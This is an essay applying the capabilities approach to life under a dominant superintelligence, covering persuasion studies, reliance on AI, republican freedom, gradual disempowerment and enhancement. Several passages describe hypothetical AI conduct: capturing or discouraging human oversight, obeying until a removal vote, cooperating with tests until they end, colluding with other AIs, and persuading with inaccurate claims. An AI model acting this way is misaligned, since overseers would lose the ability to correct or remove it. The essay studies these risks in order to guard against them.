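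The exception for health and safety is the most likely to grow. Claassen (2014), in *Capability Paternalism*, finds in Nussbaum's statements five categories in which a capability theory more or less has to promote functionings, and he argues that some of these categories tend to expand. Anyone who wants people to keep their capabilities has a reason to care about whatever maintains them, and sleep, exercise, diet and company all affect what Rima will be able to do at seventy. A government knows only roughly how such habits affect later capabilities and could never police them. A superintelligence might know that her third late night this week will shorten her healthy old age by eleven minutes. If protecting her future capabilities justified controlling what she does now, the system could control most of her life to keep her options open.

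Ian Carter, also writing in 2014, traces the difficulty to the reasons capability theorists have for valuing freedom. If a capability matters because of the functioning it leads to, a government has a reason to promote the functioning directly whenever people don't choose it. If it matters regardless of any functioning, theorists seem to be fetishizing freedom. Carter responds that freedom also has a value that doesn't depend on what the options are. He thinks only this would remove all paternalism from the approach. But the more weight a superintelligence gave to this value, the less reason it would have to build a school before another games arcade.

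Jessica Begon keeps a long list of capabilities but changes what the items mean. In her version, justice gives people control over certain areas of life, not just the ability to perform particular functionings. Someone with no interest in sex, for example, has what she needs if she can decide what part it plays in her life. This seems a better standard for a superintelligence than Nussbaum's wording. Rima's sleep falls within an area she should control, so the system has a reason to tell her how the late nights will harm her but no authority to end them. Begon's version also adds some of the process aspect to the list, because a system that arranged Rima's health perfectly without her would not have given her control of it. Her version is less helpful for infants or contaminated food, where requiring the outcome still seems right.

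### Steering people who are free to choose

Control over a choice means little if someone else can reliably influence what a person decides. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), participants in an online experiment chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was clearly better. The share choosing the better fund rose by over 20 percentage points when a chatbot promoted it and fell by almost 30 when a chatbot promoted the worse one. Everyone had the same two options, so listing those options would not reveal the chatbot's influence. The chatbot was just as influential when the researchers presented it as a bank's and disclosed the bank's interest in the choice.

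AI is now more persuasive than professional persuaders, at least in text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a human persuader, and rated their agreement again. The AI moved them 4.6 points further than elite debaters, including four world champions, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7, compared with a conversation on a neutral topic.

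The AI's advantage came mainly from the amount it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Inaccurate claims were linked to persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones, and participants could barely tell which persuaders were making things up. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that models could increase belief in conspiracy theories as well as reduce it. Instructing a model to give only accurate information made it far less effective at promoting conspiracy theories.

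A defender of the system could reply that giving people good reasons does not threaten their freedom. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which offers reasons people can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses their judgement by deceiving them. There is evidence that AI often persuades by offering reasons. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI that argued against conspiracy theories remained about as effective when the researchers dropped the instruction to persuade and let it simply present facts and counterarguments. It was much less effective when they told it to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument.

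Still, the unrestricted AI in Hackenburg's experiments made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the median conversation lasted 14 minutes. Nobody can inspect reasons at that rate, so a superintelligence could say only true things and still leave people with no practical way to judge them. Warning people may not help much. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a general warning gave some protection in two studies with 3,208 people, but in *Just the Facts*, telling participants that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference.

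But the influence of present systems has limits. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied 3,160 people. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the open conversation shifted it by 21. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence outside experiments of the influence one would expect from the experimental results.

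These results are good evidence that an AI can't easily change people's minds without their noticing. They are less reassuring about a superintelligence. The covert chatbot had to wait for its users to bring up the policy, and people can avoid an openly persuasive chatbot by not talking to it. An agent that largely determined living conditions could raise a subject as often as it liked, through teachers and entertainment as well as conversation. It could also influence choices without arguing. If it put on twenty events every Friday and never included a political meeting, Rima would have plenty of choice but might never think of going to a political meeting.

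### Handing the decision over

People also give their decisions away to AI. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic, used AI classifiers to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. Severe potential for false beliefs, the most common severe problem, appeared in only 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. But moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three problems appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those on software development.

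Some users asked Claude what to say at every step of a romance, and it supplied the exact messages, the emojis and the number of hours to wait before replying. Other users sent messages that Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". These cases pass both of Sen's tests, because the users could have written their own messages and nobody made them ask.

Sharma and colleagues regard some reliance on AI as harmless. A person who uses GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars has lost a skill but can still live by their own values. Reliance becomes harmful when people stop working out what they value, or act on somebody else's answer. This is hard to detect from user ratings, because users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm above average. Ratings were low when users showed signs of having acted against their values, often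 including regret, but high when they had come to believe something false. A superintelligence that learned what people wanted from their approval could therefore learn to take over their decisions.

The study covers only Claude, and the researchers saw each conversation in isolation, so they usually couldn't tell what a user did next. It mostly measures the potential for harm.

In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether AI assistants support people's control over their own lives. They used a language model to write 3,000 messages from imaginary users, 500 for each of six behaviours, and gave the messages to 25 models. Another model scored the answers against a list of faults. The table shows the average score for each behaviour.

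| What the assistant should do | Average score |
|---|---|
| Respect a user's unusual values | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | 39.6% |
| Leave important life decisions to the user | 39.2% |
| Help a student learn without giving the answer | 33.5% |
| Avoid taking on a close personal or professional relationship | 33.0% |
| Ask for missing information | 24.2% |

No developer's models did well at everything. Anthropic's scored highest on leaving important decisions to users (59.5%) but lowest on respecting unusual values (25.1%). In the tests of unusual values, a user might care more about palindromes than money, and the assistant was supposed to respect that preference when helping. An assistant that steers such a person towards the money makes the mistake that the capabilities approach should prevent.

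Developers have since replaced many of these models, and some of the scoring is debatable, since a lonely person might reasonably want an AI companion. Sturgeon and colleagues warn against treating the scores as a target. Their more lasting finding is that more capable models did not reliably give more support to people's agency. On the relationship tests, one version of Claude 3.5 scored 93.5%, while the later Claude 4 Sonnet scored 12.7%. Developers who want a superintelligence to leave decisions to people therefore could not expect intelligence alone to produce that behavior, and would have to train and test for it.

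### What the system would have to add

To preserve choice when it provides capabilities, the system would also have to get people's permission before acting for them in personal matters. Rima could authorise it to book her Fridays, but she should be able to withdraw the permission easily, and it should lapse after a while so that she has to decide whether to renew it. The system could still suggest possibilities that people hadn't thought of. Dara might never ask for a reading teacher, but the system could tell her about one and let her decide whether to enrol.

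People would also need to be able to create options the system hadn't planned. If Rima wanted to hold a political meeting on Friday, she should be able to find a room and invite whomever she liked, even if the system predicted it would waste her time. Otherwise the system could determine much of how people lived just by deciding what to offer.

The system should require an outcome only in a few cases, which should be public, and someone other than the system should have to approve any new ones. If it could add exceptions itself, it could always justify another by finding a habit that threatened someone's future capabilities.

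A superintelligence's advice would have to be true, and brief enough for people to question. Researchers could test whether it was steering people by giving similar groups the same options but different honest advisers, each stressing different considerations. If the groups' choices differed by about 50 points, as they did between the two chatbots promoting different funds, the advisers would be determining much of what people chose. The system could then present both cases, or say less. This test would work for a choice between two funds, but much less well for advice spread over a lifetime. Perhaps only another system of similar ability could tell whether a superintelligence had selected true statements to produce a particular decision, and that system would help only if the superintelligence did not control it.

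## Whether people can keep political control under a dominant superintelligence

Rima, in the example above, can send away the car the system ordered, but that gives her no say over the rules the system follows. Nussbaum includes this kind of say in the tenth item on her list, control over one's environment. The political part of that item is being able to "participate effectively in political choices that govern one's life", and the material part covers property and work.

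It is hard to see how a dominant superintelligence could give people the capability for political control. Suppose a town votes to remove a dam that the system wants to keep. If the town can enforce the vote, the system does not have decisive power over how people live there. If the town can't, the dam comes down only if the system allows it, and people seem to lack the capability however well the system treats them.

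A defender of the system might answer that it has carried out every vote for fifty years and will carry out the next one. Whether that is enough depends on what freedom requires.

### Kind masters

The philosopher Philip Pettit argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that freedom requires more than the absence of interference. In his theory, one agent dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces the agent to respect the interests of the people affected, as they themselves see those interests. The laws of a well-run democracy interfere with citizens without dominating them, because citizens can contest the laws. A slave owner who never gives an order still dominates the slave, even without interfering.

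As Qizilbash explains in *Some Reflections on Capability and Republican Freedom*, Pettit's favourite example is Nora in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*. Her husband lets her do almost anything she likes, and though he forbids macaroons, she can hide them in her skirts. She is still not free in Pettit's sense, because he could become stricter whenever he chose.

The computer scientist Marvin Minsky said in 1970 that if computers took control, people might be lucky enough to become their pets. Much later work has tried to make good treatment more likely by designing a "friendly" superintelligence that cares about human interests. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023) that people would be enslaved even if this work succeeded, because their freedom, like a pet's, would depend on their master's permission.

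Sparrow argues that the system could not avoid this by asking people what they want and then doing it. He agrees that AI can help people pursue their own goals, but he holds that power is compatible with freedom only if it is "hostage to reason". Whoever has the power must justify its use in terms people accept, and people must be able to stop it when they are not convinced. The ultimate check on a government is that its citizens can overthrow it. A superintelligence that could defeat any attempt to restrain it would fail the second condition, even if it gave excellent reasons for everything it did.

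Sparrow admits that a system certain never to *want* to harm people pushes republican intuitions to their limit, but he still thinks people would be unfree, because the system could harm them if it wanted to. In his view, they would be free only if it could not act against their interests at all.

He also uses Pettit's "eyeball test" of whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. People under a superintelligence would have a reason to please it, as dogs please their owners, and worrying about its reaction would make it harder for them to plan. This part of the argument seems weaker, since people would probably stop flattering a system once they learned that flattery made no difference, although they would still be unable to remove it.

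Sparrow concludes that anyone who thinks AI research might produce a superintelligence should reconsider doing the research. He allows that people might sometimes have good reason to accept life as pets, but says the benefits would have to be spectacular.

### Luck's comparison with God

In *Freedom, AI and God* (2024), the philosopher Morgan Luck restates Sparrow's argument in three premises:

1. People should want freedom.
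2. If they should want freedom, they should want to live without a master.
3. If they should want to live without a master, they should hope that nobody ever creates a friendly superintelligence.

The third premise depends on the claim that such a system could interfere arbitrarily in people's choices. Luck tests this claim by replacing the system with God. For the argument to work, this being must only be at least as powerful, knowledgeable and good as the friendly AI, and able to intervene in the world, even if it never does.

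| Sparrow's point about a friendly AI | The same point about God |
|---|---|
| Its good intentions don't prevent domination, because people can't control what it does | God would know people's interests better than they do, but they couldn't control God either |
| People could not overthrow it | People could not remove God from power |
| If it were unable to want to harm people, it might not be a real agent | A perfectly good God can't want to do wrong, yet few people think this stops God from being an agent |
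| People could not face it as equals | People would be even less equal to God |

The third row counts against Sparrow's argument because it suggests that a system with built-in limits could still be an agent. The other three rows imply that anyone who accepts the argument should also hope that God doesn't exist. Many people would reject that conclusion, including some atheists who wish there were a God.

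Luck would give up the first premise, and argues for this with two imaginary futures. In both, luxury corrupts humanity, which decides to attack every alien civilisation that might become a threat. In one future the superintelligence can't act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the other, the superintelligence is able to act against those interests and stops the attack. The second future is better, even though the superintelligence dominates people in it. Luck concludes that people should want "optimal" freedom, which is as much freedom as they can have while a suitable agent can still interfere when interference is right. Parents have this kind of power over their children, and the philosopher Anca Gheaus has argued that removing it would deprive children of good care and intimacy. Luck does not claim that adults are like children, or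 that a friendly superintelligence would be good overall.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks domination is worse than every alternative. But the story is about preventing mass murder, and most people already accept that a government may stop its citizens from killing foreigners. The story gives no reason for a superintelligence to make ordinary local decisions, such as where a town builds its school.

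The comparison also assumes that a superintelligence would be good, which is the point most in doubt. Luck's God is good by definition, but people would have to find out whether a superintelligence was good, and if they couldn't remove it, they couldn't correct a mistaken judgment. Luck is not confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of agent.

Luck also accepts that people would be less free. By Nussbaum's standard, that loss would wrong them even if accepting it were the best choice available, because no gain elsewhere makes up for a missing capability.

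### The generous ruler

It is less clear whether a person lacks a capability that somebody provides as a favour. Pettit (2001) argues in *Capability and Freedom* that she does. He starts from the idea behind Sen's malaria example, that a person can be free without making every choice herself, as long as her preferences determine what happens.

Pettit adds that a free person's preferences must be decisive whatever they are, because otherwise a prisoner could become free by learning to enjoy prison. They must also be decisive whether or not anyone powerful likes her. Otherwise, a servant could become free by learning to like a master or getting used to flattering him.

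Pettit then imagines an oil-rich ruler who, perhaps on a whim, spends his fortune on his poor subjects. They get plenty of food, excellent teachers, subsidised helicopters and treatment at the best foreign hospitals, and they may turn any of it down. Pettit says they have excellent prospects of functioning well but lack the corresponding capabilities, because the ruler could stop at any time, even if he almost certainly never would. A superintelligence that kept everyone healthy and educated would be in much the same position as the ruler.

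Sen replied to Pettit with three cases of a disabled woman who can't leave her house without help. In the first, nobody helps her. In the second, volunteers or a social security system always help her, so she goes out whenever she likes. In the third, she has well-paid servants who must obey her. Sen agrees that she has a kind of freedom in the third case that she lacks in the second. But Pettit's theory counts her as unfree in both of the first two cases, and Sen objects that this would make social security irrelevant to disabled people's freedom. He thinks freedom has several aspects, and that Pettit's theory describes one of them but doesn't replace capability.

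Sen's historical example is Akbar, the Mughal emperor who let everyone in his empire follow any religion. Most of his subjects were not Muslims and had faced discrimination, so they gained a great deal of real freedom, but they could not have stopped Akbar if he had decided otherwise.

Sen seems to be right about most of Nussbaum's list. If a superintelligence keeps people healthy, they really are able to be healthy, even if they would be more secure without depending on it. The political half of the tenth capability is different because it is a kind of control. The disabled woman can go out whether she relies on volunteers or servants, but a town has less control over its dam if another agent can ignore its vote. Akbar's subjects gained freedom of worship but no share in governing the empire. One can therefore accept Sen's reply and still think that people need more than a superintelligence's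 favour to have political control.

Qizilbash suggests that the capabilities approach could also recognise the problem through the social bases of self-respect, which are on Nussbaum's list. If the disabled woman can't respect herself while she relies on volunteers, she lacks a capability in the second case that she has in the third. But Nussbaum does not regard all dependence as humiliating, since everyone depends on others as a child and some people do so all their lives. She also warns that talk of someone's need for care can hide the fact that they could live independently with better-designed public spaces. People could make the same complaint about a superintelligence that managed their town because the town's institutions were too complicated for them to run.

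### Losing control without a takeover

People could also lose political control without any system seizing it. Jan Kulveit and colleagues described this process in 2025 as "gradual disempowerment". They argued that AI could become more competitive than humans in almost every role, including labour, decision-making, art and companionship. Economies and governments respond to people partly because they need human participation, so people would have less influence as that need declined. Officials might still hold elections while AI systems made most of the important decisions.

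Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before competing with AI acting alone. If these teams work more efficiently but give less weight to human values, their success could make important work serve those values less, even though people still take part in it.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) compares the result to a government that Alexis de Tocqueville feared in the nineteenth century, which mildly provides for people but keeps them in "perpetual childhood". *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) reports three forms of disempowerment that Bales distinguished in 2024. AI could actively exercise power over people, undermine their ability to get what they want, or play the key role in deciding humanity's future. The healthy, idle residents imagined earlier can get most of what they want but have no part in deciding their future.

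*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that the process is, at a guess, about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It also suggests that people could deal with the problems as they appeared. It adds that even handing decisions to AI might be good if the AI were aligned, since humans are often selfish and incompetent, and good decisions could give people more effective control over their situation.

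That last point is reasonable as long as people can take the decisions back. A permanent transfer of power is more like selling oneself into slavery. Nussbaum says nearly everyone who uses the capabilities approach would prohibit slavery even if a majority favoured it or the slave had signed a contract. A vote to let a superintelligence rule forever would also bind the people who voted against it and everyone born later.

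Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society that gradually becomes powerless without much resistance. All their feedback loops make the problem worse, and none includes people's ability to notice what is happening and organise against it. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and workers in creative industries have already gone on strike over AI. Jedlička adds that skilled professionals may be better placed to organise than earlier workers, and that Europe, China and the United States are unlikely to follow the same path because their institutions are so different.

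These are good reasons to doubt that disempowerment is inevitable or would happen everywhere at once, but they are less reassuring about the period after a superintelligence exists. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-enhanced security forces to hold back any revolution. Resistance would have the best chance while governments and companies still needed people's cooperation.

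### Property and paid work

People who no longer earned much could still have economic power if they owned things. Two common proposals are that everyone should own shares in the whole economy through index funds, and that states should tax AI systems. *Also very rough response*, a comment defending the gradual disempowerment argument, replies that it is hard to build an index of an economy during a radical technological transition, and that property rights may not be stable. A dominant superintelligence would make them less stable. Irena might own a house and shares, but if the system alone could enforce her ownership, she would depend on its willingness to do so.

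Nussbaum's list also includes the right to seek work "on an equal basis with others". This right would be nearly worthless if nobody wanted to hire humans, even though everyone would have it equally. Nussbaum also wants people to use practical reason at work and to have relationships of mutual recognition with their colleagues. A superintelligence could support this without a labour market by giving everyone an income and leaving people to run some schools, theatres and care homes themselves. But it couldn't restore the bargaining power that workers have when an employer needs them, because a strike would put no pressure on anyone if machines could do the strikers' work instantly.

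### What control could people keep?

A superintelligence could have decisive power over most of life and still be unable to resist a few decisions. Its designers might make it incapable of obstructing a vote to switch it off or change its rules. Sparrow worries that a system with fixed motives would act on a fixed idea of human interests, which might come to differ from people's own. This design would avoid much of that problem by fixing a procedure instead, so people could change their minds about what they wanted.

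People would then hold a real veto over the system, though they would not control its daily decisions. They might be afraid to use the veto if their hospitals would fail the next morning, or the system might persuade them never to use it. *The Veto Variable* argues that even a correctly specified welfare objective barely penalizes capturing human oversight. A system that cared only about welfare would therefore have little reason to keep the veto effective. The veto could also do harm in Luck's story, because people determined to attack the aliens could switch the system off first. The greatest difficulty is building such a system, and Sparrow doubts that anyone could impose these limits on a superintelligence.

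Pettit's account of democracy suggests a weaker form of control. He observes that citizens influence a government without choosing its policies, because it fears their reaction, activists press it on their behalf, and its members must live under their own laws. A superintelligence might have nothing to fear from protesters, but its designers could try to make its success at its own goals depend on people's success at theirs. People would then have some indirect influence, but only as long as the system couldn't undo the arrangement.

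Dividing power among several AIs could also help. Suppose there are three systems, any two of which can override a human decision, and each has a 10% chance of trying to. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least two try is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8%. If the three are copies of one model with the same faults, it is still 10%. Several different systems would therefore be safer than one, but people would be relying on the systems to disagree. People would have power of their own only if each system needed their support against the others, as large parties in a parliament sometimes need a small one, and two superintelligences might find it easier to make a deal with each other than with people.

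A superintelligence could leave local matters to people, who would run their own schools and water supply and settle their own land disputes. This would give them direct control over much of what affects them every day, which would be a large gain by Sen's standard. Dara could argue her land claim before a council with the power to decide it. But the system would set the limits of local power and could change them, so people would not control how much they governed. Self-government would still keep their political skills alive, so a town that had run its own water supply for thirty years could use a veto over the system with much less fear.

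A right to leave would let people choose whether to live under a superintelligence only if they had somewhere else to go. When Nora leaves her husband at the end of Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, she enters a world that does not belong to him. If a superintelligence controlled every country, people could move only within its territory. It could set aside land and promise to stay away, and those who moved there might govern themselves completely, but they would depend on that promise unless they could defend the land. The option to leave would give those who stayed behind influence only if the superintelligence wanted them to stay.

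Of these arrangements, only the veto would give people control over the system itself. Local self-government is much easier to provide, and a well-meaning superintelligence could offer it immediately.

### What would settle the matter

Part of the disagreement is about what it means to participate "effectively". In two hypothetical towns, the system has carried out every vote for fifty years. People in the first town could have enforced the votes themselves, but those in the second could not. Someone who sees no important difference between the towns has little reason to object to a friendly superintelligence on grounds of political control. Those who think the second town lacks something agree with Pettit, and further facts about how well the system behaves would not change that.

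Whether people could regain control is a factual question. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a future in which people are numerous and prosperous but have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's direction. It counts the loss as permanent only if they also have no realistic way to regain that influence. A superintelligence's long record of obedience would be weak evidence that they still could, because a system that planned to resist only a vote to remove it would have the same record until that vote.

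Practical tests would help show whether people still had political control. A town could vote against the superintelligence's strong advice on something important and then carry out the decision without its help. The town could also run its hospitals, courts and water supply for a month with the system disconnected. Engineers could check whether people alone held the physical means of shutting the system down.

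Before a superintelligence exists, researchers could track how often organised opposition changes the way companies and governments use AI. If people kept all their formal rights but won less and less often, that would support Kulveit and colleagues, whereas continued wins in some countries would support Jedlička. These tests are most informative while AI systems are fairly weak, since a superintelligence might recognise a test and cooperate until it was over.

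## Human enhancement and the species norm

Human enhancement means using technology to raise people's abilities above the usual human level, as opposed to curing illness. A superintelligence might be able to make people think faster, remember more and live much longer. Faster thinking and better memory would make it easier for people to keep political control. Whether a superintelligence would owe people any enhancement depends partly on the species norm, Nussbaum's idea that a species' characteristic form of life determines which capabilities its members can claim.

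### Sesha and the chimpanzees

In *Frontiers of Justice*, Nussbaum uses the species norm to explain what society owes Sesha Kittay, who will never learn to talk. Some utilitarians compare people with severe cognitive disabilities to chimpanzees with similar mental powers, and conclude that we have the same duties to both. In *Human Dignity and Political Entitlements*, Nussbaum (2008) finds this comparison misleading. Many chimpanzees can learn some language, but it isn't essential to life in a chimpanzee community, so nobody has a duty to teach them. Human life depends on language, and a child with a profound cognitive disability can't live happily among chimpanzees instead. Her parents and carers are human, and so is anyone she might have children with. She therefore has a claim to the same ten capabilities as everyone else.

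The norm is also a reason to treat Sesha's condition. Nussbaum says in *Frontiers of Justice* that a decent society would cure her if it could. Doctors can't, but a superintelligence might. The cure would give Sesha abilities far beyond any she has had, but it would still count as treatment, because the norm is based on the abilities of the people she lives among, not on her own past abilities.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* distinguishes the biological sense of "human", a member of the species, from the moral sense, a member of the moral community. Nussbaum's norm starts from the species, but she then judges which of its typical abilities a dignified life needs, which is why her list leaves out cruelty. A trait can also be typical of humans without being worth keeping. Most people's close-up eyesight gets worse in their forties, and nobody thinks reading glasses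 violate the human form of life. Nussbaum considers talk of what is "natural" unhelpful, since boxing gloves and steroids are both unnatural, but boxers should have only the gloves.

In a 2007 review of *Frontiers of Justice*, the reviewer objects that a species norm is incompatible with Darwinism, because species keep evolving new norms and capabilities. This is not much of a problem at the speed of natural evolution, which leaves thousands of years to revise a list. It is a serious problem if a superintelligence could change human abilities within one generation. The norm could then support any of three conclusions:

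- The system doesn't owe people enhancement, because enhancement would take them above the norm.
- The system owes people enhancement when other people's enhancement has raised the level of ability they need to take part as equals.
- The system should not enhance people if doing so would end the form of life that gives the list its content.

### Treatment up to a human level

Nussbaum comes closest to the first conclusion in *Genética y Justicia* (2002), an essay that discusses *From Chance to Choice*, by the philosophers Allen Buchanan, Dan Brock, Norman Daniels and Daniel Wikler. They would use genetic medicine to correct defects that leave people below a threshold of basic human abilities, but mostly not to raise anyone above it. One of their reasons is that people have different ideas of the good life, and so disagree about what a better human being would be like. Nussbaum agrees that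 medicine should aim at a core of common human abilities and leave room above it for many plans of life.

The line between treatment and enhancement is sometimes arbitrary. One child is short because a tumour has damaged the pituitary gland, and another is short because both parents are. They may suffer the same teasing, but only the first has a defect. Buchanan and his co-authors still keep the distinction as a guide to what a fair health plan should cover. A superintelligence with vast means would need this guide much less, because it could treat both children, if they wanted, without taking anything from anyone else.

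The argument from disagreement is also weaker than it looks, because it only justifies not giving everyone the same enhancement. If Irena asks for a better memory and her neighbour asks for perfect pitch, the system can help both without deciding what an ideal person is like. At most, then, the norm implies that refusing Irena would do her no injustice, not that the system ought to refuse.

Bringing everyone up to the norm could also do harm. Nussbaum writes that her daughter was born with a perceptual and motor impairment that would probably have put her below the threshold that *From Chance to Choice* sets. She could read at two but couldn't tie her shoelaces until she was eight, and other people mocked her for years. Nussbaum thinks any decent mother would have chosen a genetic repair beforehand. Looking back, she doesn't want her daughter to have been "fixed", because her daughter's funny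 and independent character is inseparable from those struggles. She doesn't propose banning such repairs, but she warns that parents are poor judges of what counts as basic human ability and may sacrifice a great deal to make their children normal. A superintelligence could reduce the pressure on parents by making life easier for clumsy or deaf children without altering them.

### When other people are enhanced

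Nussbaum takes another case from the same book. Katherine and Bill apply for the same management job. Katherine's application includes a certificate showing that a company called Opti-Gene has improved her memory and immune system. Bill, who couldn't afford this, says that hiring her because of the improvements would violate equal opportunity. Katherine replies that the job should go to the best candidate, and that she is the best.

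Bill is as able as he was before Katherine went to Opti-Gene. If she is the only enhanced candidate, he can apply elsewhere. If nearly everyone is enhanced, the level of ability he needs will have risen above his own. He may never get a skilled job again, and he will have lost the opportunity to seek work on equal terms, which is on Nussbaum's list.

Nussbaum doesn't say that this would entitle Bill to enhancement, but her argument about Sesha suggests that it would. Sesha has a claim to language because she has to live among people who talk. By the same reasoning, someone who has to live among people with enormous memories has a claim to whatever those people have made necessary. Neither can move to a community where people don't need the missing ability.

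This can sometimes be done without changing the person. A ramp gets a wheelchair user into the courthouse, just as the ability to walk would. Similarly, Bill might need a good electronic memory or an employer who divides the work differently. He would have a claim to enhancement only if no such change were enough.

### Two hundred healthy years

The first item on the list is being able to live "a human life of normal length". Suppose people live to about 85, and a treatment would give them 200 healthy years.

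If "normal" meant what the median person gets, the system's duty would depend on how many people it had already treated. Suppose a treatment extends lifespan from 85 years to 200. If 40% of people receive it, the median lifespan is still 85, and the other 60% have no claim to more. Once 60% have received it, the median is 200, and the remaining 40% have a claim to another 115 years. The system could avoid the duty forever by treating slightly less than half the population.

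Nussbaum doesn't understand the word this way. She notes that life expectancy at birth seems to have been around 35 in ancient Greece and was still under 40 in many countries in 2008. People in those countries may have thought it natural to die early, but the causes were poverty, dirty water and distant clinics. She calls prolonging life "a very good thing", unless the life is no longer anything like a human one, as in a persistent vegetative state, or a mentally fit person freely chooses to stop. She condemns extending the lives of a privileged few while ignoring everybody who dies young. So the 200-year treatment would be good, and giving it only to favourites would be wrong, but she doesn't say that each person is entitled to it.

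The case for an entitlement is stronger once some people have been treated. At 2% a year above inflation, 1,000 dollars invested at the age of twenty grows to about 3,600 dollars by 85 and about 35,000 by 200. If the town also required its mayors to have seventy years' experience of public work, nobody who started at twenty and died at 85 could qualify. Untreated people would live as long as before but lose much of their economic and political power. The system could respond by offering them the treatment, or by getting the town to tax very old fortunes and drop the rule about mayors. If the treatment is safe and nearly free, there is little reason not to offer it, but changing the rules would still matter to anyone who turned it down.

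### Odysseus on Calypso's island

In Homer's *Odyssey*, the goddess Calypso offers Odysseus immortality and eternal youth if he stays on her island. He admits that his wife Penelope is less beautiful and will grow old, but chooses to go home to her. In her essay *Transcending Humanity* (1990), Nussbaum asks why readers want him to refuse. She answers that much of what people value in a life makes sense only within human limits. Gods have little use for courage, since nothing can do them serious harm. *Moral Luck and the Fragility of the Good Life*, in First Things, quotes her similar, earlier claim that there is "no courage without the risk of death or of serious damage". Running a race would also be a very different achievement for runners who never tired.

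Nussbaum approves of striving to overcome some human limits, like an athlete's attempt to run faster than anyone has before. But she objects to the wish to leave human life altogether for the life of another kind of being, as if that would be a better life for us.

The 200-year treatment seems to be on the right side of this line. Treated people would still be born helpless, love people they could lose, and die. Even if nobody aged, a 1 in 2,000 chance of a fatal accident each year would limit the average life to about 2,000 years, so people would still have occasions for courage. The form of life would change by degrees, though. In a stable population where everyone lives to 85, about 21% of people are under eighteen. If everyone lived to 200, it would be 9%, and people would see much less of childhood around them.

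In *We Can Flourish as More than Human*, the philosopher Russell Blackford (2004) accepts much of Nussbaum's account of flourishing but denies that it counts against enhancement. Nussbaum describes humans as beings between the beasts and the gods, and Blackford argues that they will still be somewhere in between however much they enhance themselves. They will need projects that challenge their new abilities, but they can flourish. He grants that people wouldn't prefer a life without hunger to one with both hunger and food, and that a godlike life might disappoint them, but he doesn't think this is a reason to refuse longer and healthier lives. He worries most about a self-perpetuating overclass of enhanced rich people, and he proposes making enhancements widely available, favouring those that help with many different plans of life.

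The philosopher Nick Bostrom goes further. In a 2005 defence of "posthuman dignity", he argued that dignity depends on what we are and what we could become, not on our origins, so people who had greatly changed themselves could have as much dignity as anyone. In a 2008 essay he argued that it could be good for human beings to become posthuman, which he defined as having health, intelligence or emotional capacities far beyond what any present human can reach. He imagines someone who improves a little every year and at 170 is stronger than ever and inventing new forms of art. If each step is an improvement by that person's own standards, it is hard to say where they should have stopped.

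In *Why Should We Become Posthuman*, Vaccari (2019) replies that arguments like Bostrom's need reasons that would hold for everyone but don't supply them, which leaves posthumanity an unintelligible idea with no moral force. This objection is fair for the more extreme changes. A person can form a reasonable opinion about living to 170, but probably not about having a mind a thousand times more powerful.

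### Using the list to set limits

Nussbaum's list can sort particular enhancements, which her story about Odysseus can't, and Goldin (2026) uses it this way in *Human Nature and the Transhuman*. Goldin would prevent a technology that merged human brains into one collective mind, because it would leave nobody able to have experiences or make works of their own choosing and would destroy practical reason and affiliation. Goldin would welcome a drug that restored emotional balance, but not one that made people immune to every unpleasant emotion, and does not object to artificial limbs or to brain implants that treat aphasia, the loss of language through brain damage. Life extension is a harder case, but Goldin suspects, against Nussbaum, that an endless life would not be a human one, perhaps because people exercise basic capabilities in ageing and facing death gracefully.

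The list is based on what people value, and Goldin admits to having no answer to a problem this creates. Almost everyone now thinks that making one's own choices is fundamental. But small implants could add up over generations until people were part of a collective mind and no longer thought so. They would then write a different list, and by that list their lives might be going well.

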